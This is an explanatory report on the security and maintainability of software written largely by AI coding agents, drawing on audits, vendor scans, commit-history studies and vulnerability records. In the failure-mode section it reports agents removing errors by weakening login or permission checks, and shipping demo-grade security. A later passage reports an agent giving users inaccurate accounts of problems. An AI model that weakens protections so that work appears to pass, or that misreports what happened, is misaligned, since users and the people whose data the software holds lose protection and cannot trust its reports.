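Perry and colleagues surveyed the participants in their experiment about how secure they thought their answers were. On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did, although their answers were usually less secure. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. This comparison comes closest to measuring overconfidence, because both groups had got the task wrong. But the 2.0 is very rough, because only two people in the control group had clearly insecure encryption code.

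People can also misjudge an assistant's effect on speed. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers thought the AI code editor Cursor had cut their working time by 20%, when it had added 19%. Those figures may well be different with today's agents, but the developers' error is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how good their AI-assisted work is.

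Acceptance is easier to record but is weaker evidence of what people believe. Fawzy and colleagues sorted 114 accounts of what people thought of AI-written code, and 68% called it fast but flawed, while only 3% described it as clean and of high quality. Many people who skip checks evidently don't think the code is good. They may consider the project unimportant or, like the builder with the 31 error messages, have no other way to continue. Such people would learn little from a warning that AI makes mistakes.

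Accepting code unread can also be reasonable, as with the page styling, but it becomes a problem when the user cannot tell which parts are harmless. In the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their own code, while people with it copied 7%. For encryption, the figures were 22% and 9%, and the other tasks showed little difference. Perry and colleagues also found that 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. People who gave secure answers reported less trust in the assistant, but this doesn't prove that distrust made their code safer, because someone who knows the subject is likely both to notice bad suggestions and to write better code.

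The same regression suggests that never having taken a security class lowered the odds of a secure answer by nearly half, about as much as having the assistant did. Both estimates are imprecise, and people who choose such classes may differ in other ways. Expertise can help even when the expert writes almost no code. One participant in the study by Borg and colleagues had 30 years' experience but had not used Java for 15. This person hardly edited the AI's code by hand, and found that pointing out a poor solution was usually enough to get a better one.

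A beginner first has to notice that a solution is poor. Fawzy and colleagues cite a study by Zi and colleagues in which students on an introductory programming course succeeded in only 32.5% of tasks testing their understanding of AI-written code. They also cite Feldman and Anderson, who found that people without programming training could produce basic programs with AI but struggled to explain what they wanted and to verify the result. Besides becoming more suspicious, the piano teacher would need a way to check the permission rules without reading the code.

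## Security audits of released applications

Audits of released software cover what set tasks and short experiments leave out, such as the settings people chose at release and the changes they requested in the second week. In the most detailed audit so far, Deng and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities in 200 publicly accessible web applications written almost entirely by AI.

### Choosing the applications

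Deng and colleagues found 74,800 GitHub projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, such as Claude Code's settings folder. They removed projects with almost no documentation, very small and very large projects, and material such as tutorials. They then kept only projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the commits and lines, which left 9,041 applications.

The 90% figures are estimates. Agents often sign their commits, for instance by naming Claude as a co-author, and the researchers counted every signed commit as AI-written. They judged unsigned commits by the style of the message, looking for emoji, structured bullet points and unusually detailed descriptions. Under this rule, code that a person typed would count as AI-written if an assistant wrote the commit message, so some of the applications probably contain more human work than the threshold allows.

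The median application had 8,254 lines of code, more than the largest prototype that Waseem and colleagues examined. The median time between the first and last commit was 8.39 days, and about two thirds of the projects took 30 days or less. About 96% were web applications. About 11% of the applications had a working link to a live version. Of these, 984 were web applications, from which the researchers drew their 200 at random.

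This sample probably resembles the work of solo developers, although the researchers did not select projects by team size. They infer from the short bursts of work that there was little time for human review. That is plausible, but a project's history would not show whether a friend tried the application or read the code before release. A working link also doesn't mean that anyone uses the application. Some of the 200 may be exercises or demonstrations that hold no real data, and a security flaw in one of those does little harm.

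### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 vulnerabilities

Coding agents, including Claude Code, did the first round of auditing. The researchers gave them published sets of instructions for finding security flaws and had them audit each application more than once, since one agent may find flaws that another misses. The agents produced 11,150 reports, or about 56 per application.

A model then merged reports that described the same flaw and removed those nobody could act on. Two of the researchers checked the rest against the code and the live site, and counted a flaw only if both thought an attacker could exploit it. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, about one for every nine reports.

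Much of that drop comes from agents reporting the same flaw several times, so it doesn't mean that eight out of nine reports were false. But false alarms are common. Invicti, which sells web application scanners, ran several static analysis tools on a large set of AI-generated applications and found that most of the commonly reported vulnerabilities weren't real. Counting unchecked alerts can therefore make software look far less secure than it is.

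The two researchers' judgements agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But both had helped design the study, so they may have shared a view of what counts as exploitable.

Deng and colleagues also tested in two ways whether their method missed flaws. In the first test, two outside security researchers audited 20 of the projects without seeing the agents' reports and found no flaws that the agents had missed. By a standard rule of thumb, zero misses in 20 projects puts the upper limit on the share of projects with such misses at about 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. In the second test, the agents audited Juice Shop, OWASP's deliberately insecure training application, and found 95.7% of its known flaws. This result is weaker evidence because many of those flaws were public before the models' training ended, so the models could have recalled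 them, much as the agents in SusVibes recalled published repairs.

### The flaws they found

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. Those 182 had a median of six vulnerabilities, and a tenth of them had about 12 or more. Deng and colleagues rated 18.47% of the flaws as critical and 47.30% as high, so 65.77% were in the two most serious categories. Because these are shares of flaws, and one application can have several, the share of applications with a serious flaw could be considerably higher or lower than 65.77%.

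Three OWASP categories account for 60% of the flaws: authentication, access control and injection. Authentication establishes who a user is, and access control determines what that user may do. Injection occurs when an application wrongly treats input as a command or code, as in SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

| Category | Share of all flaws | Applications with at least one | Critical or high |
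|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 28.6% | 64.0% | 79% |
| Injection | 16.8% | 54.0% | 74% |
| Authentication failures | 14.8% | 51.5% | 71% |

The 64% for access control is more informative than the headline 91%, which includes applications whose only flaw was minor. For example, the researchers counted inadequate security logging as a vulnerability and found it in 28.5% of the applications, but rated only 16% of these flaws critical or high. Access control flaws were usually serious, and 77% of them were in the backend, where the server should have checked the user's permissions.

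### Eight ways the flaws arose

Two researchers independently investigated how each flaw arose by reading the faulty code, the comments around it and the commits that produced it. They described each cause in their own words, then merged their descriptions into eight "failure modes". Their initial labels agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82.

| Failure mode | What happened | Share of flaws | Critical or high |
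|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | Nobody stated a necessary protection, and the agent left it out | 55.5% | 58% |
| Demo-oriented design | The design included a stand-in for real security that was good enough for a demonstration | 14.7% | 79% |
| Incomplete change propagation | A protection covered some parts of the code but not others that needed it | 9.3% | 66% |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent got rid of an error by weakening a protection | 8.4% | 77% |
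| User-dependent security | Security depended on a step that the user did not take | 6.1% | 67% |
| Forgotten obligations | A security task put off during development was still undone at release | 4.2% | 90% |
| Hallucination | The code relied on an invented technical fact | 1.1% | 62% |
| Insecure instructions | The written instructions asked for something unsafe | 0.8% | 100% |

Hidden security rules are those that experienced developers take for granted. Someone who asks for a booking page is unlikely to specify that the server should hash passwords before storing them or check permissions itself instead of trusting the browser. Failures to follow these rules account for more than half of all the flaws and about half of the serious ones.

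In demo-oriented design, by contrast, the weak protection is visible in the code. The agent might write an "encryption" function that anyone can reverse, or use a fixed key meant for demonstrations, and note in a comment that this is good enough for now. A programmer reading the file would probably notice the comment and question it, but vibe coders don't see it because they don't read the code.

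Incomplete change propagation and function-fix side effects usually arise later, while the user is adding features and reporting errors. In one application, the agent added a key check to a new group of functions but left 11 older ones open, so anyone could still use those without a key. A function-fix side effect might start with the piano teacher reporting that parents get an error when they log in. The quickest fix may be to relax the login check, and the teacher would then see a working page and consider the problem solved.

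Forgotten obligations cause few flaws, but those flaws are the most likely to be serious, excluding the nine that came from insecure instructions. In one case, the database had no password field when the agent wrote the login function. The agent left a note to add the password check later and let in anyone who entered a registered e-mail address. Nobody added the check before the application was released.

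User-dependent security arises when the agent relies on the user to know about a routine step. One application exported its database as backup files, which the owner was supposed to exclude from the public project. The owner uploaded them with everything else, exposing users' names, e-mail addresses and scrambled passwords. Deng and colleagues argue that responsibility doesn't match ability in such cases, because the agent does most of the design and programming but leaves the final safeguards to a user who may not know they exist.

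Models may invent technical facts more often than the 1.1% for hallucination suggests. Most invented functions cause an error, so someone notices and the agent corrects them before release, and the audit could find only those that caused no obvious trouble. One application called an encryption function that did not exist, but its error handling hid the failure and the program kept running without effective encryption. The figure for insecure instructions is probably too low as well, because the researchers could count an instruction only if it survived in the project's files or comments, and most people give their instructions in a chat.

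The 55.5% for hidden rules may be too high for the same reason. A forgotten task often leaves a note, and a demonstration shortcut often has a comment explaining it. If an agent took a shortcut without commenting on it, a researcher would see only a missing protection and might well classify it as a hidden rule. The two researchers' close agreement shows that they applied the categories consistently, but they could not see the original conversations. They replayed 70 cases, in 1,680 runs, to find which changes to the model, prompt or harness would prevent the flaws.

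### How much weight the 91% can bear

Deng and colleagues found flaws in 182 of the 200 applications they audited (91%). The sampling error is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% (by Wilson's method, which suits percentages near 0 or 100). If they had audited all 984 deployed web applications in the same way, they would very likely have found flaws in more than four out of five.

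The number of flaws is less stable than the share of applications with at least one. An earlier version of the paper set the threshold for AI authorship at 85%, which gave 10,517 applications. It reported 1,471 vulnerabilities in its sample of 200, 24% more than the current version. Changing the sample and what counts as a vulnerability can evidently change the total a good deal.

The larger problem is that the study has no matched sample of applications built without AI. A fair comparison would require such applications to be similar in size, purpose and age, written by one person and audited in the same way. In OWASP's data, 3.74% of applications had broken access control, compared with 64% in this study, but Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly because the scope and methods differ so much.

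According to Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), 78% of the applications it scanned had at least one flaw and 51% had a high-severity one. Among applications that had been active for at least a year, only 6.5% had no flaws. Corporate software therefore looks about as bad as the AI-written applications when measured by the share with any flaw, but this comparison is crude because the flaws were counted differently. Veracode counts what its scans report, including old flaws in third-party packages, whereas the audit counted only flaws that two researchers agreed were exploitable.

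*SWE-chat* offers a closer comparison, using commits from people who work with coding agents. It ran a static analysis tool before and after each commit and counted the new security alerts. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 alerts per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written by people alone and 0.15 for those that a person and an agent wrote together. This suggests that handing the whole job to an agent carries more risk than working with one, but nobody confirmed that the alerts were real vulnerabilities, and people may give agents different work from what they do themselves. If agents write more of the login pages and database functions, their code will attract more alerts even if it is as secure as what a person would write for the same task.

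Using AI to audit the applications could bias the number of reported flaws in either direction. Claude Code wrote many of the applications and also helped audit them, so it may have missed the same flaws both times, leaving the count too low. An agent can also convince a tired reader that a harmless oddity is dangerous, which would make the count too high. The human checks and the 20 independent audits make a large error unlikely.

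All the applications have public code, which itself creates some flaws. The uploaded backup files exposed people's data because the project was public, and the same mistake would have been much less serious in a private project. But people who publish their code may also be more careful, or at least more experienced, than those who don't. The restriction to two tools seems to matter less, because Deng and colleagues analysed the Claude Code and Lovable projects separately and found a similarly high share with vulnerabilities in both groups and a similar ranking of causes.

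Size also affects how the results look:

| Lines of code | Applications | Flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

Larger applications had more flaws in total but fewer per 1,000 lines. A larger share of their code may have little bearing on security, such as page layouts, or the auditors may have found a smaller share of their flaws. The data are not enough to tell which. The total matters more to the people whose data an application holds, because an attacker may need only one serious flaw. Small applications are safer by that measure, but even the smallest group averaged about two flaws per application.

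### Scans by security companies

Deng and colleagues could read the code of every application in their sample. The code of most applications is private, so security companies have examined them from outside. Escape, which sells security scanners, used its own to scan more than 5,600 live applications, most of them made with Lovable (*Methodology*). It collected their addresses from Lovable's public directory, Reddit and Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet.

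Escape reported over 2,000 vulnerabilities, more than 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data. The personal data included medical records and bank account numbers, even though the company had excluded sites it could identify as health-related or educational. One of its tools looked for keys and database addresses in the code that each site sends to a visitor's browser. Others sent harmless requests to those addresses to check whether the databases responded without a valid login.

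Many Lovable applications keep their data in a Supabase database and send every visitor a token for connecting to it. This is safe only if the database has sound access rules, and the vulnerability CVE-2025-48757 resulted from inadequate rules.

Escape's scan found about 0.4 vulnerabilities per application, compared with 5.9 in the audit by Deng and colleagues. This difference is weak evidence of which applications were safer, because Escape avoided intrusive tests and examined the sites mostly without logging in. Its scan could detect that a booking application's database was open to everyone, but would usually miss a flaw that let one customer read another's invoices. The company calls its results a lower bound, which is fair for the applications it scanned, but these may not be typical because many came from places where owners promote their work.

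RedAccess, another security firm, similarly scanned applications made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Futurism, citing Wired, reports that the firm found 5,000 with virtually no security or login, and that 40% exposed sensitive data. The 40% is the more worrying figure, because some applications, such as one that only displays a restaurant's menu, don't need a login.

Tenzai, a start-up that sells automated security testing, had five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) each build the same three applications from the same instructions. According to the abstract of a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026), the instructions specified the functions and technology in detail but gave no security guidelines. The researchers looked for flaws with static analysis tools, Claude Code and Tenzai's own hacking agent, and people verified every finding. The abstract reports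 70 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, and SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69.

That is nearly five per application, close to the average in the audit of released software, although Tenzai used different tests and only three designs. The company had hoped to learn which tool was the most secure. Its researcher Ori David, quoted by Holmes and McLaughlin in *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, said that there was no real winner and that all of the tools did "a pretty bad job".

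Some of the flaws arose because the instructions did not spell out common-sense rules. Four of the five agents built a shop that accepted orders for a negative number of items, and three allowed negative prices. In a test that Tenzai had designed to invite the flaw, all five wrote a function that outsiders could use to make the server contact any address. The agents also almost always left out general defences, such as a limit on login attempts to make passwords harder to guess. These omissions fit the pattern of hidden security rules.

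The studies disagree about injection. Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting in any of its applications, while Deng and colleagues found some kind of injection flaw in 54% of theirs. A third company, Xint, had expected many injection flaws in AI-built test applications but reported that they "barely showed up". *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* (Leano, 2026) describes that study as covering 28 codebases, which Xint scanned with its own commercial product.

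There are several possible reasons. The released applications may come from older models, and their owners could ask for anything, whereas Tenzai specified a standard set of technologies. According to AppSec Day Israel's abstract, the agents often failed to clean up text typed by users, but the frameworks they used made it harmless. This could also explain why models do so badly on cross-site scripting in Veracode's tests, where a short piece of code may have no framework around it. Code that bypasses the framework loses this protection. In one released application, the agent's code inserted outside text directly into the page, which allowed cross-site scripting.

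Access control was a problem in all of these studies. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* reports that flaws that let users reach other people's data made up 11% of the flaws in Xint's small new applications and 28% of those in one large application that AI had rebuilt and tried to make more secure. In the large application, for example, someone who managed one discussion board could edit another. The comparison includes only one large application, which differed from the small ones in more than size.

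Tenzai's explanation is that agents do well where a flaw has a standard remedy. SQL injection has one that works in almost any program, but no framework can supply the rule that a piano teacher's assistant may see the calendar but not the invoices. The teacher could give the agent that rule, but this may not be enough. Tenzai's instructions specified who was allowed to do what, and the agents still made more mistakes as the rules became more complex.

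## What code histories show about defects and upkeep

An audit examines an application at one moment, while a project's history records who changed which lines and when. The history can therefore also show whether anyone later repaired a flaw and whether the code became harder to work on. "Technical debt" is programmers' term for shortcuts that make later changes slower, more expensive or riskier. For example, suppose the piano teacher's agent writes the lesson price into three separate files. The application works, but when the price goes up, somebody has to find and change all three.

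### Finding the AI's commits

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* points out that many assistants leave signatures that can identify AI work down to a single commit. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for four kinds of signature: a known bot's login, an assistant's e-mail address, an assistant's name in the author field, and a line naming an assistant as co-author. Other researchers use such signatures to trace published vulnerabilities to AI-written commits.

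Liu and colleagues ran the same static analysis programs on the changed files before and after each signed commit. They counted a warning as introduced if it appeared only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it appeared only before the commit. This separates the AI's changes from what was already in the project, which a scan of the finished code cannot do.

Signatures are fairly reliable where they exist. Two of the researchers checked 99 commits by hand and confirmed every attribution, but they relied on the same signatures and messages, so they could not establish who had written the code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports a stricter test on 325 accepted pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, sometimes together with a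 person, and 6.2% were human work.

AI-written code that carries no signature is a bigger problem. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents were widespread in the newer projects it covered, and suggests that much agent activity probably still goes undetected. Outsiders can't see private projects at all. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used internal GitHub data and found that public traces identified only 24.2% of the people who used autonomous agents in November 2025.

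Liu and colleagues also kept only projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked. This cut 587,118 candidate projects to 12,770, or about 2%, and would almost certainly have excluded the piano teacher's application. Further filtering left 302,579 commits from five assistants in 6,299 projects. Many of these projects probably have several people who read the code.

### What the commits added and removed

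The commits introduced 484,366 issues:

| Type of issue | Introduced | Share of all issues | Commits that introduced at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue, but those that did introduced an average of 17.5 each. The share varied between assistants, from 7.5% of commits for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, though people may use the tools for different work.

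A code smell is a pattern that makes code harder to understand or change without necessarily causing a failure. The most common smell was code that handles every possible error the same way. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a function that ignored any failure to load a file. If the booking application ignored failures to send reminder e-mails, it could stop sending them without anyone seeing an error.

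Undefined names account for 82% of the correctness issues. A program that uses a name nobody has defined usually fails when it reaches that line. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, the agent Devin wrote code that passed on a value called "cache" that did not exist, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. One missing definition can trigger a warning wherever the name occurs, so the 23,856 undefined-name warnings probably come from far fewer mistakes.

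One rule about file paths accounts for 8,677 of the security warnings, or 38%. It flags code that builds a file's location from a variable, which is dangerous if a visitor can choose the value to reach private files, but harmless if the program sets it. A second rule, about how programs insert values into text, accounts for another 21%. Liu and colleagues say that their security category includes risky patterns that nobody can currently exploit. The 22,687 warnings therefore aren't comparable with the 1,186 vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues confirmed by hand.

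Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of 99 warnings and judged 85.9% valid. But since fewer than 5% of all issues concern security, a sample of that size would contain only about five security warnings. The check therefore supports the figures for code smells much better than those for security.

The commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they added. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, and they added more correctness issues than they removed. Liu and colleagues suggest that assistants are good at repetitive tidying and worse at changes that require understanding how the program behaves. That is plausible, but codebase growth alone could produce a similar result, because scanners flag some new code no matter who wrote it.

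The counting rules also slightly favour the AI. A new warning counted only if it was on a changed line, while any warning that vanished counted as fixed, even if the agent deleted the whole function. Liu and colleagues did not compare the commits with human ones, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so a supposedly human sample would contain some AI work. Their results therefore can't show whether people would have added fewer security issues.

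### How long problems and code survive

Liu and colleagues searched the latest version of each project for 464,900 of the introduced issues and found that 105,364 (22.7%) remained. The share differed little by age, at 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that most of the issues that disappear do so fairly soon and that the rest tend to stay, although the older commits also came from older tools.

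The researchers counted an issue as resolved if somebody deleted or rewrote the file, so a resolved issue was not necessarily repaired. The 22.7% survival rate is also less exact than it looks. The accuracy figures from the hand check imply that about half of the 99 sampled issues were still in the code, roughly twice the overall rate. The sampled issues may have come from only a few commits, so they don't provide a better estimate, but they suggest that survival varies greatly between commits.

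Other researchers track every added line, whether or not a scanner flags it, and compare AI-written lines with human ones. Their results conflict. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) checked lines for up to three weeks and found that human code stayed unchanged more often than code from any of the five agents studied. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects for at least five months. Counting each pull request once, they found that lines from developer-supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, were about 24% less likely to change at any given moment than human lines in the same project.

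Rahman and colleagues then analysed their data in 88 ways to find out how much such results depend on method. The choice of method hardly ever reversed the result for supervised agents, but it determined the result for Devin, which works more independently. When every line counted as separate evidence, Devin's lines changed sooner than human ones in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. That number fell to three, no more than chance would produce, when the analysis allowed for the fact that one commit often changes hundreds of lines in a project.

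Code may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody understands it well enough to change it, so long survival isn't necessarily a good sign. The comparison also includes only lines from pull requests that projects had accepted, so it may leave out the agents' worst work, whereas everything the agent writes goes into the teacher's application.

### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

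*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares whole projects instead of single commits. It matches 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for the code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not, then subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. This removes lasting differences between projects and trends that affect all of them, but projects in the second group may have used other AI tools.

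The sample is closer to solo work than the one Liu and colleagues used. A project needed only 10 stars to be included. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, and at least a quarter had at most one.

In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. On average, static analysis warnings rose by 30%, and code complexity, an estimate of how hard code is for a person to follow, rose by 42%. Both stayed high.

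Most of the extra warnings came from the extra code. When the researchers adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on the number of warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Developers using Cursor therefore seem to have produced the usual problems faster, in somewhat more complex code. This is milder than the headline figures suggest, but a solo developer still has to deal with every problem alone. The increases were also larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings had made at least 80% of the commits, as a solo developer would.

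It is harder to explain why the gain in speed was brief. He and colleagues estimate that warnings and complexity slow down later work, but that canceling the gain would take a roughly fivefold increase in warnings or a threefold increase in complexity. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor, which would not show in the settings file. The data end in August 2025, and today's agents may be better at keeping code simple and at working with complicated code.

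### Errors fixed before the commit

A commit history omits any mistake that an agent makes and corrects before saving its work. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) recovered some of these mistakes from the transcripts of one project, a 21,000-line Python tool that works out the format of messages used by Apple's system software. Claude models wrote all the code and 1,467 tests over several weeks, following 678 instructions from the user.

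The available transcripts cover 105 occasions when Claude wrote code. On 15 of them (14.3%), the tests later exposed a real error, which Claude corrected before committing anything. Eight of these errors were in the tests themselves, and three came from tests that Claude had not updated after a correct change. The other four (3.8% of the occasions) were in the tool's own code.

The 14.3% is therefore not the share of released code that was faulty, and it excludes any faults the tests missed. Since Claude also wrote the tests, it could have built the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests, as in the login system that Waseem and colleagues described.

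The project is still an encouraging example of what one person can build without writing any code. But this user knew the subject and kept asking for checks. Nearly a fifth of the requests told Claude to review code or test results. Comparing the tool's output with that of other decoders also exposed some errors. The piano teacher has no similar reference for checking who should be able to see an invoice.

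Leith also compared Claude's statements to the user with the code and the project's records. About 94% of simple factual statements and 90% of diagnoses of a problem's cause were accurate. Because a response usually contained several statements, between a fifth and a quarter of responses had at least one error. In one case, Claude said the user could not find a file because it was in Claude's separate workspace, but the file had never existed because every attempt to create it had silently failed. This user could investigate further, but someone who cannot read code may have only the agent's explanation to rely on.

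### What review contributed

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm where developers produced more code than their colleagues could review. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among both users and non-users, so they could not tell how much of it AI had caused.

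The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Review, however, changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Automated review may have caught what people used to catch, so this result does not show that the lost human review had contributed little. The researchers could not measure the effect of automated review because it arrived for everyone at about the same time. Reversals are also a crude measure of quality. A team will quickly reverse a change that breaks the login page, but one that lets a customer read another customer's invoices may stay until somebody notices, and colleagues were now commenting on a much smaller share of the changes. The researchers conclude only that quality did not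 drop suddenly, and say that they cannot rule out hidden harms.

A person still approved about two thirds of the firm's changes, and software checked most of them, so the firm is a poor guide to working without review. Even in organisations, though, a second person did not review every change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

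Review may also limit how much software people release. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
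| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work that people still do, such as reviewing pull requests, fitting changes together and managing releases. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. The researchers assume in their model that AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it, except where automation is complete, so they cannot use the model to test whether the review was necessary. The release figure covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tools, which excludes most of the sample.

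The number of new applications rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. A larger share of new applications failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers could not tell whether these applications were poor or just hard to find. Either way, many flaws in new software probably affect very few people.

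The study left out Lovable and Replit because they mainly serve people who are not developers. These users may see a much smaller gap between writing code and releasing it. Those who work alone have no reviewer to slow them down or stop a bad change.

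## Published vulnerability records and known breaches

Published vulnerability records are stronger evidence than static analysis warnings, because each describes a specific flaw that somebody found in released software and reported. Such a report usually leads to a security advisory, a public notice of the flaw and the affected versions. Many advisories also include a CVE number.

In May 2025, Hanqing Zhao and colleagues at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab began searching advisories for flaws that AI had introduced. "We want real numbers," Zhao said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026). The team publishes its count of these flaws on its *Vibe Security Radar* dashboard.

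### From an advisory to an AI signature

Suppose the piano teacher publishes the code of the booking application and other teachers install it. One of them reports that any parent can open another family's invoices, and the owner publishes a repair and an advisory. The radar would handle this case in five steps:

1. It collects the advisory from one of several public databases, such as GitHub's or the US National Vulnerability Database.
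2. It follows the advisory's links to the commit that repaired the flaw. If there is no link, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory.
3. It takes the code that the repair changed and looks up which earlier commit wrote it. Git, the system that records the project's history, has a function for this called "blame".
4. It checks that earlier commit for the signatures of about 40 code assistants, ignoring bots that only do routine jobs such as updating dependencies.
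5. A language model reads the repair to work out what the flaw was, and then judges whether the signed commit caused it.

The third step works best when the repair replaces faulty lines. If the flaw is a missing permission check, the repair only adds lines, so the search must rely on the surrounding code, which may come from a different commit. Missing protections such as this were the largest group of flaws in the audit by Deng and colleagues. According to Vibe Security Radar, blame sometimes leads to the wrong commit, and the project relies on the model's check to catch such errors.

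That check has limits too. According to Georgia Tech SSLab, a model screens the cases first and is right about roughly 80% of those it keeps. An AI agent then investigates the project's history in more depth. The dashboard lists GPT-5.4 as the verifier of its recent entries, whereas people confirmed the flaws in that audit. SSLab warns that its results may contain errors.

By 20 March 2026, the radar had found 74 cases. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that 14 were critical in severity and 25 were high. About 18 dated from 2025, six from January 2026, 15 from February and 35 from March. The latest available count, 78, covers 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, so it leaves out most of 2026.

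Of those 78 vulnerabilities, 43 (55%) were critical or high severity. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal et al., 2026) found a similar share, 50%, among other recent advisories on GitHub, so there is little sign that the AI-linked flaws were unusually severe.

### Neither a rate nor a ranking

Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories that the radar scanned, or about 11,200, had a repair it could work from. Of these, 78 (0.7%) led to an AI-signed commit that the model classified as the cause. In the rest, a person may have written the faulty code, or an assistant may have written it without leaving a signature. Dividing 78 by all the scanned advisories gives 0.2%, but that total includes the advisories without a usable repair, so the figure is weak evidence that AI causes very few vulnerabilities.

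In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026), Zhao argues that the count of 74 AI-caused vulnerabilities, out of about 50,000 public ones, is too low because the radar fails to recognize some AI code. Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If the count were right, Zhao says, AI code would have to be "orders of magnitude safer" than human code, which is not credible.

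Missing signatures surely explain part of the gap, but so does the age of the code. People often find vulnerabilities in code written several years earlier, before agents were common, whereas the 4% describes new commits in early 2026. Comparing the 4% with the 0.7% of traceable cases also shrinks the gap to a factor of about six. The count therefore can't show that AI code is safer or how many AI-written flaws the radar misses.

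Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases across open-source software. This is an informed guess based on projects such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had more than 300 advisories at the time. Zhao describes OpenClaw as heavily vibe-coded, but says that its authors had stripped most traces of AI, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. If AI had caused all 300, the true number for OpenClaw would be 15 times the confirmed one. OpenClaw is an extreme example, and projects that keep their AI signatures would need a much smaller correction. Nobody has measured how common each kind of project is.

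The radar is also a poor way to judge which assistant is safest. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, GitHub Copilot for four, Devin for two, and Cursor and Aether for one each. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code always leaves a signature, whereas the suggestions Copilot makes as a programmer types leave none. A tool that stopped signing its commits could almost disappear from the list. A fair ranking would also have to account for how much code each tool wrote and what kind of software it was for.

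The rise from six cases in January to 35 in March is just as hard to interpret. Developers were committing more AI-written code, so the number of flaws would have grown even if the code had become somewhat safer. People were also finding and reporting more vulnerabilities of every kind. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026. Segal and colleagues report that GitHub's reviewers approved 10,492 of the advisories published between January and 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 for each of the three previous years. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes part of the faster discovery to AI.

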